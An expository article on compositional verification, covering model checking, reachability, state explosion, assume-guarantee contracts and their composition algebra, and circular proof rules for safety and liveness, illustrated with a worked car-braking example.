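# Compositional verification of cyber-physical and AI systems: proving a large system safe by proving its parts

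## What is formal verification, and why do large systems defeat it?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a model of a system meets a precise statement of what the system should do. Engineers have applied it to processors, compilers, operating-system kernels and the control software of aircraft and metro lines. They also apply it to cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and acts on a physical process, as in a car, a drone or a railway. Its main weakness is that the work required usually grows exponentially with the size of the system. Compositional verification tries to avoid this growth by dividing the system into pieces, proving something about each piece, and deriving the property of the whole from those results. Verifying the whole system at once is called monolithic verification.

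Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. A distance sensor measures the gap. A software controller reads the measurement and decides when to brake. The brakes slow the car once the command arrives. Each of these is a component, meaning a part of the system with stated inputs and outputs. What would it take to prove that the car never hits the obstacle?

### Models, traces and specifications

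A proof has to be about a mathematical object, so the first step is to replace the car with a mathematical model. A state records everything that matters at one instant, which here means the gap, the speed, and whether the brake command is on. A model consists of the possible states, the states in which a run may start, and a rule that determines which states can follow which. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) describes the classical discrete version, a transition system. Its rule may allow several successors to one state, which is useful when nobody knows exactly how slippery the road is. One run of the system produces a trace, the sequence of states it passes through (or, for a physical quantity, a signal over time). A specification defines precisely which traces are acceptable. For the car, those are the traces in which the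 gap stays above zero.

A test inspects only one trace, so even a thousand tests can miss the trace that ends in a crash. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017) argue in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that most approaches based on simulation are therefore insufficient, because verification has to account for every possible behaviour. Falsification, which is related to testing, deliberately searches for a trace that breaks the specification. Finding such a trace proves that the specification can be violated, but a search that finds none may have missed one. A proof covers every trace of the model, including those nobody thought to try. It covers only the model, however, so a car proved safe can still crash if its real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones.

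The two main kinds of specification are safety and liveness properties. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes a safety property as "nothing bad happens" and a liveness property as "something good happens". For example, "the car never hits the obstacle" is a safety property, while "the car eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. A car that never moves satisfies the first but not the second, so a system can be proved safe and still be useless. A finite recording can show that a car violated the safety property by crashing, but it can't show that the car violated the liveness property, because the car might still arrive later. A requirement with a deadline, such as "if the light is red, the car stops within three seconds", is a safety property even though it requires something good to happen, because a finite recording can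 show that the car missed the deadline.

### Three ways to get a proof

Model checking tests whether a system meets its specification by exhaustively searching the system's states. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Sifakis with Jean-Pierre Queille in France, developed it independently in the early 1980s. The engineer writes the specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. To check a safety property, the model checker starts with the initial states and repeatedly adds every state that can follow those already found, until there are no new ones. If none of these states is bad, the property holds. Otherwise, the path to the bad state is a counterexample, which an engineer can use to find the fault. Clarke thought it impossible to overestimate the value of counterexamples, and some people use model checkers only to find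 them. For one widely used temporal logic, the running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of states and transitions, which can be very large.

Theorem proving derives the specification from axioms by rules of inference and does not need to check states one by one. It relies mainly on invariants. An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it always holds. A counter that starts at 0 and repeatedly adds 2 has infinitely many states, but the invariant "the value is even" takes two lines to prove. Finding the right invariant and filling in the argument can be difficult. Clarke and colleagues recall that before model checking, when proofs were written by hand, proving a very short program correct could take a lengthy paper. Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle now check each step, so trust in the proof rests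 on a small checking program, and automated solvers do much of the routine work.

Invariants work for continuous physics too. Suppose the state x changes according to dx/dt = f(x, u), where u is the control input, for instance the braking force. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a certificate as a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on a chosen safe set. The safe set must lie inside the permitted states. And at every point of its edge, where h(x) = 0, some available input must satisfy

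∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ 0.

This condition means that when the system is at the edge of the set, some available control keeps h from falling. If h is smooth and its gradient is nonzero at the edge, the condition holds exactly when every state in the set has a control that keeps the system inside forever. This makes the problem much simpler, because the condition is checked at individual points rather than over infinitely many whole trajectories, but someone still has to find h.

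Reachability analysis can run forward or backward. A forward computation finds every state the system can reach from its initial states, and if none of them is unsafe, the system is safe. A backward computation finds every state from which the system could reach an unsafe one. Bansal and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The analysis controls one aircraft, treats the other as an adversary, and finds every configuration from which the adversary can bring the two closer than that, whatever the first aircraft does. The Hamilton–Jacobi method, which their tutorial covers, does this by giving each state a value that measures how close the system comes to danger under the best control and the worst disturbance. With the usual sign convention, a negative value means that the system can't avoid danger in the worst case. The method handles nonlinear motion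 and sets of any shape, and also yields a controller that keeps a safe system safe.

Exact reachable sets tend to have awkward shapes, so many tools use an overapproximation, a model that allows every behaviour of the real component and possibly more. If none of the model's behaviours includes a crash, none of the real component's behaviours does either. The same reasoning works for any property that must hold for all behaviours, but it cannot prove that the component has some good behaviour, since that behaviour may exist only in the model. The extra behaviours can also include crashes that the real system rules out, called spurious counterexamples. For example, a model of a car that allows for ice on every road will contain crashes that could not happen on a dry road. Tools usually test a counterexample against a more detailed model and, if it proves spurious, refine the approximation and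 try again.

A method is sound if everything it declares proved is true of the model, and complete if it can prove every property that is true of the model. Checking one fixed overapproximation is sound but, in general, incomplete, so a failed proof may mean only that the approximation was too coarse. For a safety argument, failing to prove a true property is a better error than declaring a false one proved.

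### How the cost grows

Suppose a system has ten components, each of which can be in any of 100 states. A joint state specifies the state of all ten, so the system has up to 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states. A computer that checked a billion joint states a second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. Checking each component separately would involve only 1,000 states and take the same computer a microsecond. In general, n components with m states each can have up to mⁿ joint states, and this growth is called the state explosion problem. Data causes it as well as concurrency, since an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states.

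Continuous systems have the same problem. Standard Hamilton–Jacobi solvers lay a grid over the state space and compute a value for every cell, so each new state variable multiplies the number of cells. Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026) point out in *HJ-Gauss* that with 100 cells per dimension, six dimensions already need 10¹² cells. At four bytes per cell, one copy of the result takes up four terabytes.

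| Components, or dimensions | Joint states or cells, at 100 each | Counted one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 200 |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 300 |
| 6 | 10¹² | 600 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1,000 |

A large number of states does not by itself make verification impossible, at least for digital systems. By Emerson's estimate, listing states one by one may be adequate for up to about a million states. But Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990), in *Symbolic model checking*, passed 10²⁰, the figure in the last row, by representing sets of states with binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure for logical formulas, instead of listing individual states. "Every state whose first bit is 0" covers half the state space but needs only a few symbols. Later refinements took the count beyond 10¹²⁰. The method depends on regularity, which circuits and protocols often have, but it can fail even on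 ordinary hardware. For example, the diagram for the middle output bit of a multiplier is exponentially large under every ordering of the variables.

Another way to avoid state explosion is to search only for short counterexamples. Clarke and colleagues report a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory cells) in which a solver found the shortest bug, 37 steps long, in 69 seconds. However, a search that finds no bugs up to a fixed depth does not rule out longer ones, unless someone can show that the depth is sufficient. Clever methods can often avoid state explosion, but they cannot eliminate it in the worst case.

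The size limit is much lower for physical systems and has hardly changed since 2015. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the point of intractability at about five dimensions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) gives the limit for grid methods as roughly five or six state variables, with even small problems taking seconds to minutes. The simplified car that Wang and colleagues use as an illustration needs five variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Modeling two such cars jointly in the obvious way gives a problem with ten dimensions.

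Molu and colleagues replace the grid with random samples, so that memory grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and they run the method on a 45-dimensional pursuit game. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate the same values. Both approaches lose exactness. The sampling scheme does not in general converge to the true solution, though its error is bounded under stated conditions. A trained certificate may not have the property it should certify, as Manganaris and colleagues note, so it must be verified separately.

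### Why learned components make it harder

In many cars the distance sensor is a camera and a neural network. The network is a learning-enabled component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) calculate that there are 256 to the power 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits. Verification tools analyse whole regions of inputs at once instead of checking each image. Even so, the problem is NP-complete for simple networks, so no known method is fast on all of them. Manganaris and colleagues add that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple kind, while robots increasingly run on transformers and diffusion models.

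Faster computers would help with size but would not supply the missing specification. A proof that the network recognises red traffic lights needs a formula that defines which arrays of pixels show a red traffic light, and nobody has one. If anyone could write that formula, there would be little need to train a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues found no consensus among researchers on how to define correctness formally for such components.

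Retraining also makes verification harder, because a proof about a network covers only one set of weights. If a developer trains the network on another month of driving data, the result is a different function with no proof. Some components keep learning in use, so checks made at design time don't cover their later versions. This is a reason to keep the learned part separate, since a monolithic proof that includes the network has to be redone whenever the network changes.

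### Two ways to cut a system

A split in space divides the system into components that run at the same time. The car, for example, can be divided into a sensor, a controller and brakes. The sensor sends a distance to the controller, the controller sends a command to the brakes, and the car's motion changes what the sensor measures next. Each component can have its own proof and its own tool, such as a model checker for the controller and reachability analysis for the brakes.

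A split in time divides one run into consecutive stages, such as a delivery drone's climb from a depot, crossing of a town and descent to a doorstep. To separate the climb from the crossing, we can define a box in the air above the depot. One proof shows that every climb ends inside the box, and a second shows that every crossing that starts inside it is safe. Each proof then covers a shorter stretch of behaviour, but the split does not reduce the number of dimensions, because both proofs still include all the drone's state variables.

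The right-hand column of the table understates the work that remains after either cut. Its thousand states cover only the checking of ten components in isolation, but whether the car stops in time depends on how the sensor's error, the controller's timing and the strength of the brakes combine. The controller's proof therefore needs a limit on the sensor's error, and somebody has to prove that the sensor stays within it. A component's contract is a written statement of what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees in return.

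## What is an assume-guarantee contract, and how do contracts combine?

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G). Whenever a component's environment satisfies the assumption A, the component must satisfy the guarantee G. The environment is everything outside the component, including the other components. The car's distance sensor might have the contract "if there is no fog, the reading is within 2 m of the true gap", which requires nothing of the sensor in fog.

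### Where the idea came from

In the late 1960s, Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed a way to prove properties of a program using a precondition and a postcondition. If the precondition holds when the program starts, the postcondition must hold when it finishes. But a brake controller is meant to keep reacting for as long as the car is running, rather than finish. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (Filippidis and Murray, 2015) describes how later researchers adapted Hoare's method to such systems. Misra and Chandy did so in 1981 for safety properties of distributed systems.

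*Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs* (Jones, 1983) deals with programs that run in parallel and change the same memory. An earlier method proved each finished program correct in isolation and then checked that the proofs did not interfere with each other. Jones thought this method was unsuitable for developing software, because the final check could expose a wrong assumption after people had already built on it. He added a rely-condition and a guarantee-condition to each program's specification. The rely-condition limits the interference the program has to tolerate, and the guarantee-condition limits the interference it may cause. Each developer can then work from the specification alone. Jones admitted that he had shown the method to work only for a narrow class of problems, and it did not yet handle deadlock.

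Pnueli's *In Transition From Global to Modular Temporal Reasoning about Programs* (1985) expressed assumption-guarantee pairs in temporal logic and gave a way to prove liveness properties from them. The word "contract" comes from Bertrand Meyer, who built preconditions and postconditions into the programming language Eiffel and called the approach design by contract. Incer Romeo's *The Algebra of Contracts* (2022) notes that Eiffel already had a rule for safe substitution, under which a specialised version of a module may weaken its assumptions and strengthen its promises, but not the reverse.

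Applying contracts to brakes and motors required a theory that did not depend on any programming language. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) sets out such a theory at book length. It treats a contract as a pair of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour can be a run of a program, a voltage over time, or both.

### The simplest proof rule

Contracts are useful because proofs about separate components can add up to a proof about the system. The simplest rule for doing this uses the notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. As *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) defines it, this formula means that whenever M is part of a system that satisfies A, the system also satisfies P. Writing M₁ ∥ M₂ for two components running together, the rule is:

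1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The assumption "true" holds in every environment, so the second line means that M₂ satisfies A unconditionally. In the car example, M₂ could be the sensor (ignoring fog for now), and A could be the statement that its readings are within 2 m of the true gap. M₁ is then everything else, and P is the property that the gap stays above zero.

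The rule is sound, and the proof takes three lines:

- Suppose some trace of M₁ and M₂ together violates P.
- M₂ took part in that trace, so by the second premise the trace satisfies A.
- The trace therefore shows M₁ violating P in an environment that satisfies A, which contradicts the first premise.

*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) contains essentially this argument for communicating programs, and also proves the rule complete. The rule is complete because, if the system satisfies P, both premises hold when A is an exact description of M₂. That choice saves no work, since checking the first premise then amounts to monolithic verification. The rule helps only if A is much simpler than M₂ and still strong enough to prove P. If M₁ and M₂ have 1,000 states each and A has 10, each check covers at most 10,000 joint states, while the whole system can have a million.

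Finding such an A is difficult. In *Proof Rules for Automated Compositional Verification through Learning*, Barringer, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003) attributed the limited practical impact of assume-guarantee reasoning to the need to devise assumptions by hand. The rule also covers only the case where M₁ relies on M₂ and M₂ relies on nothing. If each component relies on the other, the obvious extension of the rule can prove false statements.

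### When does a component satisfy a contract?

The definitions below follow *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023). Let B be the set of all conceivable behaviours of all the system's variables. For the car, one behaviour records the gap, the reading, the brake command, the speed and the weather over a whole run, whether or not that run is physically possible. A property is the subset of behaviours in B that meet some criterion, and a component is the subset of behaviours it allows. The sensor allows every behaviour in which the reading is accurate, whatever the brakes do. When two components M₁ and M₂ run together, only the behaviours that both allow can happen, so their composition M₁ ∥ M₂ is the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂.

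In a contract C = (A, G), both A and G are properties. An environment E is acceptable if E ⊆ A, meaning that all its behaviours satisfy the assumption. A component M satisfies the contract, or implements it, if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every acceptable E. We only need to check the largest acceptable environment, which is A itself. So M implements C exactly when

M ∩ A ⊆ G, or equivalently M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A,

where ¬A is the set of behaviours outside A. In words, every behaviour of the component either meets the guarantee or breaks the assumption. A sensor that gives random readings in fog but accurate ones otherwise implements its contract.

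Two contracts can look different and still have the same environments and implementations. For example, "if there is no fog, the reading is accurate" is equivalent to "if there is no fog, then either there is fog or the reading is accurate". Replacing G with the largest equivalent guarantee, G ∪ ¬A, avoids such duplicates and puts the contract in saturated form, in which A ∪ G = B. All the formulas below are for saturated contracts.

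The definition has two degenerate cases. If no behaviour satisfies the assumption, every component implements the contract. A component that allows no behaviours implements every contract, because the empty set is a subset of any G. Nobody can build such a component, but a model can contain one by mistake, for instance when two requirements contradict each other.

### Operations on contracts

Refinement compares two contracts. C₁ refines C₂, written C₁ ≼ C₂, if

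A₂ ⊆ A₁ and G₁ ⊆ G₂.

So C₁ accepts every environment that C₂ accepts and allows no behaviour that C₂ forbids, and any component that meets C₁ can be used wherever C₂ is required. A sensor contract that assumes no fog and guarantees an error of at most 1 m refines the original, which allows 2 m. A 1 m contract that also assumes daylight does not refine the original, because it excludes night driving, which the original allows. The original does not refine the daylight contract either, because it allows a larger error.

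Composition gives the contract of two connected components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

The composed guarantee is that both components' guarantees hold. The composed assumption includes the extra term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) because A₁ ∩ A₂ alone would be too demanding. Suppose the sensor assumes no fog, and the rest of the car, grouped into a second component, assumes accurate readings and a dry road. The intersection would then require accurate readings from the world outside the car, even though providing them is the sensor's job. The extra term removes this requirement. If a behaviour has no fog, a dry road and accurate readings, it lies in A₁ ∩ A₂. If the readings are inaccurate despite those conditions, the sensor has broken its guarantee, so the behaviour lies in the extra term. The composed assumption therefore covers every behaviour with no fog and a dry road, and the car needs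 only those two conditions from the outside world.

The formula follows from a principle that, according to Incer and colleagues, Abadi and Lamport were the first to state. For any implementations of the two contracts and any environment that the composed contract accepts, the two implementations together must implement the composed contract, and each of them, together with the environment, must be an acceptable environment for the other. Composition is the smallest contract with these properties, meaning that it refines every other one. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, called such rules subtle. The components' promises depend on each other, since each component has to keep its promise only if the others, which are part of its environment, keep theirs.

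Composition also preserves refinement. If a supplier delivers a sensor with a stricter contract than the one ordered, the contract of the whole car can only get stricter. A carmaker can therefore check once that the composition of its subcontracts refines the contract for the car, send the subcontracts to different suppliers, and know in advance that the delivered parts will work together if each part satisfies its contract.

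Conjunction combines several contracts for one component:

C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂).

Suppose one contract requires the brakes to slow the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road, and another requires 5 m/s² on a wet road. Their conjunction covers both kinds of road and requires the appropriate braking on each. The guarantees do not conflict because, in saturated form, the first requires nothing on a wet road and the second requires nothing on a dry one. Merging is a different operation, for requirements that apply at the same time, such as a chip's function and its power consumption. It would be wrong for the two brake contracts because the merged contract would assume a road that is both wet and dry.

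The quotient is the contract for a missing component. If C₁ is the contract for the whole car and C₂ is the contract for its sensor, then C₁/C₂ is the least demanding contract for the rest of the car that ensures the whole car satisfies C₁. Nobody knew whether assume-guarantee contracts had a quotient until Incer Romeo and colleagues found a formula for it in 2018.

| Operation | What it is for | Assumption | Guarantee |
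|---|---|---|---|
| Composition, C₁ ∥ C₂ | Two connected components | (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Conjunction, C₁ ∧ C₂ | One component, different conditions | A₁ ∪ A₂ | G₁ ∩ G₂ |
| Merging, C₁ • C₂ | One component, simultaneous requirements | A₁ ∩ A₂ | (G₁ ∩ G₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ A₂) |
| Quotient, C₁/C₂ | The component still missing | A₁ ∩ G₂ | (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂) |

### Does the car stop in time?

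Now give each part of the car a contract with numbers in it.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | No fog | The reading is within 2 m of the true gap |
| Controller | A reading is always available | Full braking begins at most 0.1 s after the reading falls to 30 m, and continues until the car stops |
| Brakes | Dry road | Full braking slows the car by at least 8 m/s² |

The contract for the whole car assumes no fog, a dry road, a stationary obstacle at least 30 m away at the start, and a speed of at most 20 m/s. It guarantees that the gap to the obstacle stays above zero. Do the three component contracts imply this contract?

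As long as the reading is above 30 m, the true gap is above 28 m, because the sensor can overstate the gap by at most 2 m. So when the reading falls to 30 m, at least 28 m remain. During the delay of 0.1 s the car travels up to 20 × 0.1 = 2 m. A car braking at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s then needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. In the worst case, the remaining gap is

30 − 2 − 2 − 25 = 1 m.

The car stops in time, so the composition of the three contracts refines the contract for the car. The calculation does not depend on how the sensor works, so the sensor could be a radar or a camera with a neural network, provided somebody has shown that its error stays within 2 m.

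Suppose the carmaker switches to a cheaper sensor with an error of up to 4 m. The worst case becomes 30 − 4 − 2 − 25 = −1 m. The contracts no longer imply safety, because they allow the car to start braking with only 24 m left and hit the obstacle at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h). This doesn't prove that the real car will crash, since the largest sensor error, the longest delay and the weakest braking may never coincide.

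The same calculation shows what would repair the proof. If R is the reading at which the controller brakes, e the sensor error, v the speed, τ the delay and b the braking, the car is safe when

R − e − vτ − v²/(2b) > 0.

With e = 4 m, changing any one of the other numbers can be enough. The delay could fall below 0.05 s, the brakes could slow the car at more than 8.33 m/s², or the car could stay below about 19.6 m/s. The easiest change is probably to raise R in the controller's contract, because R is just a number in the software. Any value above 31 m works, and 32 m restores the original margin of 1 m. Only the controller's proof has to be redone. The drawback is that the car brakes earlier. With R = 32 m, it will brake with 36 m still to go if the new sensor understates the gap by 4 m.

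We can also solve the inequality for the sensor. With the original controller and brakes, the error must be less than 30 − 2 − 25 = 3 m. This is a simple example of a quotient, because it derives the missing sensor's contract from the contracts for the car and its other parts.

### Has anyone checked the algebra?

A proof built from contracts depends on correct formulas for combining them, and it is easy to swap a union and an intersection. In a 2020 book review for Formal Methods Europe, the reviewer of the 2018 monograph complained of typographical errors in the mathematics and had to spend significant time working out what the text was supposed to mean.

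In *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021) formalised the theory in Coq, a proof assistant, and knew of no earlier machine-checked version. They proved that saturating a contract does not change what satisfies it. They also proved that the formula for one contract refining another is equivalent to its intended meaning, which is that every implementation of the first contract also implements the second, and the first accepts every environment of the second. Conjunction is the least demanding contract that refines both of its parts. Composition has the three properties required by the Abadi–Lamport principle and refines every other contract that has them. The paper's printed definition of conjunction swaps union and intersection, an error that is absent from the Coq code and illustrates why the formalisation was worth doing.

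The formalisation's theorems assume that all components share the same variables, which real components rarely do. For components with different variables, Kastenbaum and colleagues proved that implementations of the parts together implement the composed contract, but they had not yet found a satisfactory theorem for the rest. They did not treat the quotient, and they tried the theory only on a simple propositional logic, leaving logics for physical motion to future work. Their composition operator also does not check that any component can meet the composed contract or that any environment satisfies its assumptions, so contradictory contracts can go undetected.

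### How Pacti computes with contracts

The formulas soon become unwieldy when applied directly, because each composition produces a longer expression than the last and the result includes the signals between components as well as the system's inputs and outputs. A carmaker that wants to know whether the car stops doesn't need to know the format of the sensor reading. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023) built *Pacti*, a tool that keeps the results short by removing the variables for these internal signals.

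Pacti writes a contract as lists of inputs, outputs, assumptions that mention only inputs, and guarantees that mention only inputs and outputs. After a composition, it simplifies the result to fit this form by narrowing the assumptions and weakening the guarantees, which loosens the contract. This is sound because composition gives the strictest contract that the system is known to satisfy, so the system also satisfies any looser one.

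One of the paper's examples connects two buffers in series. The first has input i and output o; it assumes i ≤ 2 and guarantees o ≤ i. The second takes o as its input and has output o′; it assumes o ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ o. Pacti removes o in two steps:

1. The second buffer needs o ≤ 1. Since the first guarantees o ≤ i, it is enough to assume i ≤ 1. The assumption i ≤ 2 is now redundant, so Pacti drops it.
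2. From o′ ≤ o and o ≤ i it follows that o′ ≤ i.

The resulting contract assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees o′ ≤ i. This simplified contract loses some information. If i is 1.5 and the first buffer happens to output 0.8, the second buffer still works, but the contract does not cover that case. Like an overapproximation, it can make a proof fail but cannot make a false claim provable.

The quotient works in a similar way. Suppose the whole system must guarantee o′ ≤ 2i + 1 when i ≤ 1, and the existing part guarantees o ≤ 2i when i ≤ 2. Pacti finds that the missing part may assume o ≤ 2 and must guarantee o′ ≤ o + 1. The authors also used the quotient to derive a contract for a pedestrian detector from contracts for a car and its controllers. At the shortest distance they considered, the detector must recognise at least 95.7% of pedestrians. That figure depends on straight-line bounds calculated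 from a sample of detection rates, so it might not hold outside the sampled range.

The first version of Pacti handled only linear inequalities, mainly using variable elimination and linear programming. Aerospace engineers have used this version for early design studies. It can handle the braking example if the speed and braking strength are fixed. If the speed can vary, the term v²/(2b) is no longer linear, and an engineer would have to replace it with straight-line bounds. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) applies the same algebra to a fragment of temporal logic that can also express liveness properties.

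In the 2023 design, the result of composing three or more components can depend on the order, because Pacti discards a signal once it has connected two components, even if a third also needs it. Pacti also does not allow composing two components if each one's assumptions depend on the other's outputs. For example, the sensor might be accurate only while the car brakes gently, and the controller might brake gently only while the readings are accurate. Each component's guarantee would then depend on the other's.

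## When may two components each rely on the other?

A car's controller and its sensor form a feedback loop, because braking changes the next reading. Most controllers work this way, so a method that allowed only one-way reliance would exclude most cyber-physical systems. The controller's proof assumes that the plant (the physical process under control) behaves as specified, and the plant's proof assumes the same of the controller.

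Suppose one component has input x and output y, and guarantees that y is always 0 if x is always 0. A second component has input y and output x, and guarantees that x is always 0 if y is always 0. The obvious rule, which *A Logical View of Composition* states for any two components, implies that x and y are both always 0.

This rule is unsound. If each component copies the other's output without delay, then y = x and x = y at every step, and both outputs can stay at 1 forever. Each component has still kept its promise, because the other's output was never 0. Abadi and Lamport conceded in *Composing Specifications* that reasoning of this kind is circular and not always valid. The composition formula for contracts avoids the error by guaranteeing only that both promises hold, which here means that either both outputs are always 0 or neither is.

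### Induction over time

The repair is to make each promise depend only on the past, and to prove the first step outright:

1. At step 0, x and y are both 0.
2. For every t, if x is 0 at steps 0 to t, then y is 0 at step t + 1.
3. For every t, if y is 0 at steps 0 to t, then x is 0 at step t + 1.

Suppose x and y are both 0 up to step t. Then y is 0 at step t + 1 by the second premise, and x is 0 at step t + 1 by the third. The first premise gives the base case, so both are 0 at every step by induction. The instant copiers fail the second premise, because their y at step t + 1 depends on x at step t + 1, which the premise does not restrict.

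Abadi and Lamport had earlier written contracts as "E implies M", where E is the component's assumption about its environment and M is its guarantee. This form lets a component break its guarantee as long as its environment breaks the assumption later. Their *Conjoining Specifications* (1995) instead requires M to stay true at least one step longer than E. If two components that rely on each other both meet such contracts, neither can break its guarantee, because the first to do so would have violated its contract.

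One example is a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One process replaces a with a − b whenever a > b, and the other replaces b with b − a whenever b > a. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b into private memory and then subtracts the copy. It would subtract the wrong number if b changed in between, so it relies on the other process not to change b while a > b. The other process relies on the first in the same way. Both assumptions hold because each process changes its own number only when that number is the larger. Each assumption is much simpler than the process it describes.

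Two components may each rely on the other if every loop of dependencies contains at least one delay. If y depends on x up to the previous step, and x depends on y up to the present step, we can prove y first at each step and then x. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), which verifies how computer networks choose routes, includes the time t in the assumptions. This orders the proof without ranking the components. *Reactive Modules* (Alur and Henzinger, 1999) gave a model that supports assume-guarantee proofs whether or not the components move in lockstep. McMillan cites an earlier version of that work among the methods for circular proofs, all of which covered only safety properties.

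### Why liveness needs more

Circular reasoning about what eventually happens can fail even when the loop contains delays. For example, suppose two components each copy the other's output with a one-step delay, and both outputs, x and y, start at 0. The first component guarantees that y is eventually 1 if x is eventually 1, and the second guarantees the converse. Both guarantees hold, because a 1 in either output appears in the other one step later. But neither output ever contains a 1, so both stay at 0 forever, and the conclusion that both are eventually 1 is false.

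The earlier induction depends on identifying the component that failed first. Abadi and Lamport, who use essentially this example, call the violation of a liveness promise a sin of omission, which does not happen at any particular instant. There is therefore no first failure, and the induction does not apply.

McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, restored the induction by running it over the time at which an obligation arises, which can be long before the component fulfils it. For the copiers, let p(t) mean "x is 1 at step t or later", and let q(t) mean the same for y. A proof of p(t) may assume q only at steps before t, while a proof of q(t) may assume p up to and including step t. In general, every cycle of assumptions must contain at least one that covers only earlier steps. The condition "if q held at every earlier step, p holds now" is a formula of temporal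 logic, so a model checker can test it.

When both outputs start at 0, most of the proof still works. For t ≥ 1, p(t) follows from q(t − 1), because a 1 in y at step t − 1 or later reaches x one step afterwards. But p(0) has no earlier step to follow from and can't be proved separately, so the rule correctly rejects the argument. If x starts at 1 instead, p(0) is true immediately, q(0) follows from p(0), p(1) follows from q(0), and so on. Each output is then 1 at every other step, as the two components pass the 1 back and forth.

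McMillan applied the rule to a processor that executes instructions out of order. An instruction waits in a slot for its operands, which may be the results of other instructions. Proving that the operands eventually arrive requires assuming that those other instructions eventually produce results, and proving that requires assuming that their own operands arrive. This circular reasoning is sound because an instruction that produces a value always enters the machine at least one time unit before the instruction that uses it. McMillan's tool reduced the problem to five model-checking tasks with at most 20 state variables each, and finished in 3.2 seconds on a 233 MHz Pentium II. The result holds for any number of registers, slots and execution units, given fairness conditions on the circuits that allocate access to them.

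Rushby (2001), in *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule*, checked the rule's soundness with the theorem prover PVS. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) shows that several sound circular rules cannot prove some true statements, typically liveness properties, and gives a new circular rule that is sound and complete. It also shows how to convert efficiently between proofs that use its circular rules and non-circular proofs. Circular rules of this kind therefore make proofs more convenient to write but do not make more statements provable.

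*Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (October 2026) addresses this question only indirectly. Its temporal logic has a "next" operator, so a contract can state the delay that the induction needs. In its emergency-braking example, the vehicle guarantees that its speed at the next step is within 0.5 m/s of the present command. The vehicle also assumes that the supervisor commands motion infinitely often, and the supervisor guarantees this if the road keeps becoming clear. But the three components form a chain. The distance to the obstacle is an external input, whereas in a real car it would depend on the speed. The example therefore does not cover mutual reliance, which rules such as McMillan's address.

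### What replaces the next step in continuous time?

A physical quantity such as speed has no next step, because there is always another instant between any two. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) therefore distinguishes two ways to satisfy a contract. A component satisfies a contract weakly if, whenever its input has met the assumption from time 0 to t, its output has met the guarantee over the same period. Weak satisfaction is enough when the connections between components contain no loops.

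Their counterexample for loops is a component whose state x starts at 0 and grows at the rate √w, where w is the input. If w stays at 0, so does x, and the component weakly satisfies the contract "if the input is always 0, the output is always 0". Now connect the output to the input. The equation becomes

dx/dt = √x.

One solution is x = 0 forever. Another is x = t²/4, whose rate of change, t/2, is the square root of t²/4. The second solution leaves 0 immediately, but there is no first instant at which it is nonzero, because at any time t > 0 it was already nonzero at t/2.

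Strong satisfaction rules this out. The output must meet the guarantee at time 0, and whenever the assumption has held up to time t, the guarantee must hold up to t + δ for some δ > 0, which may depend on t and the trace. If the component above delays its output by a fixed time T, it satisfies the contract strongly with δ = T, and the loop stays at 0. Sampling the output at intervals, as a digital controller does, also works.

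The proof resembles the induction over steps. Suppose the guarantees hold up to some time but not beyond it. If they also hold at that time, strong satisfaction makes one component's guarantee hold slightly longer, and weak satisfaction then makes the other guarantees in the loop hold for that longer time too. This contradicts the assumption. One strongly satisfying component in each loop is enough, just as one delay was enough before.

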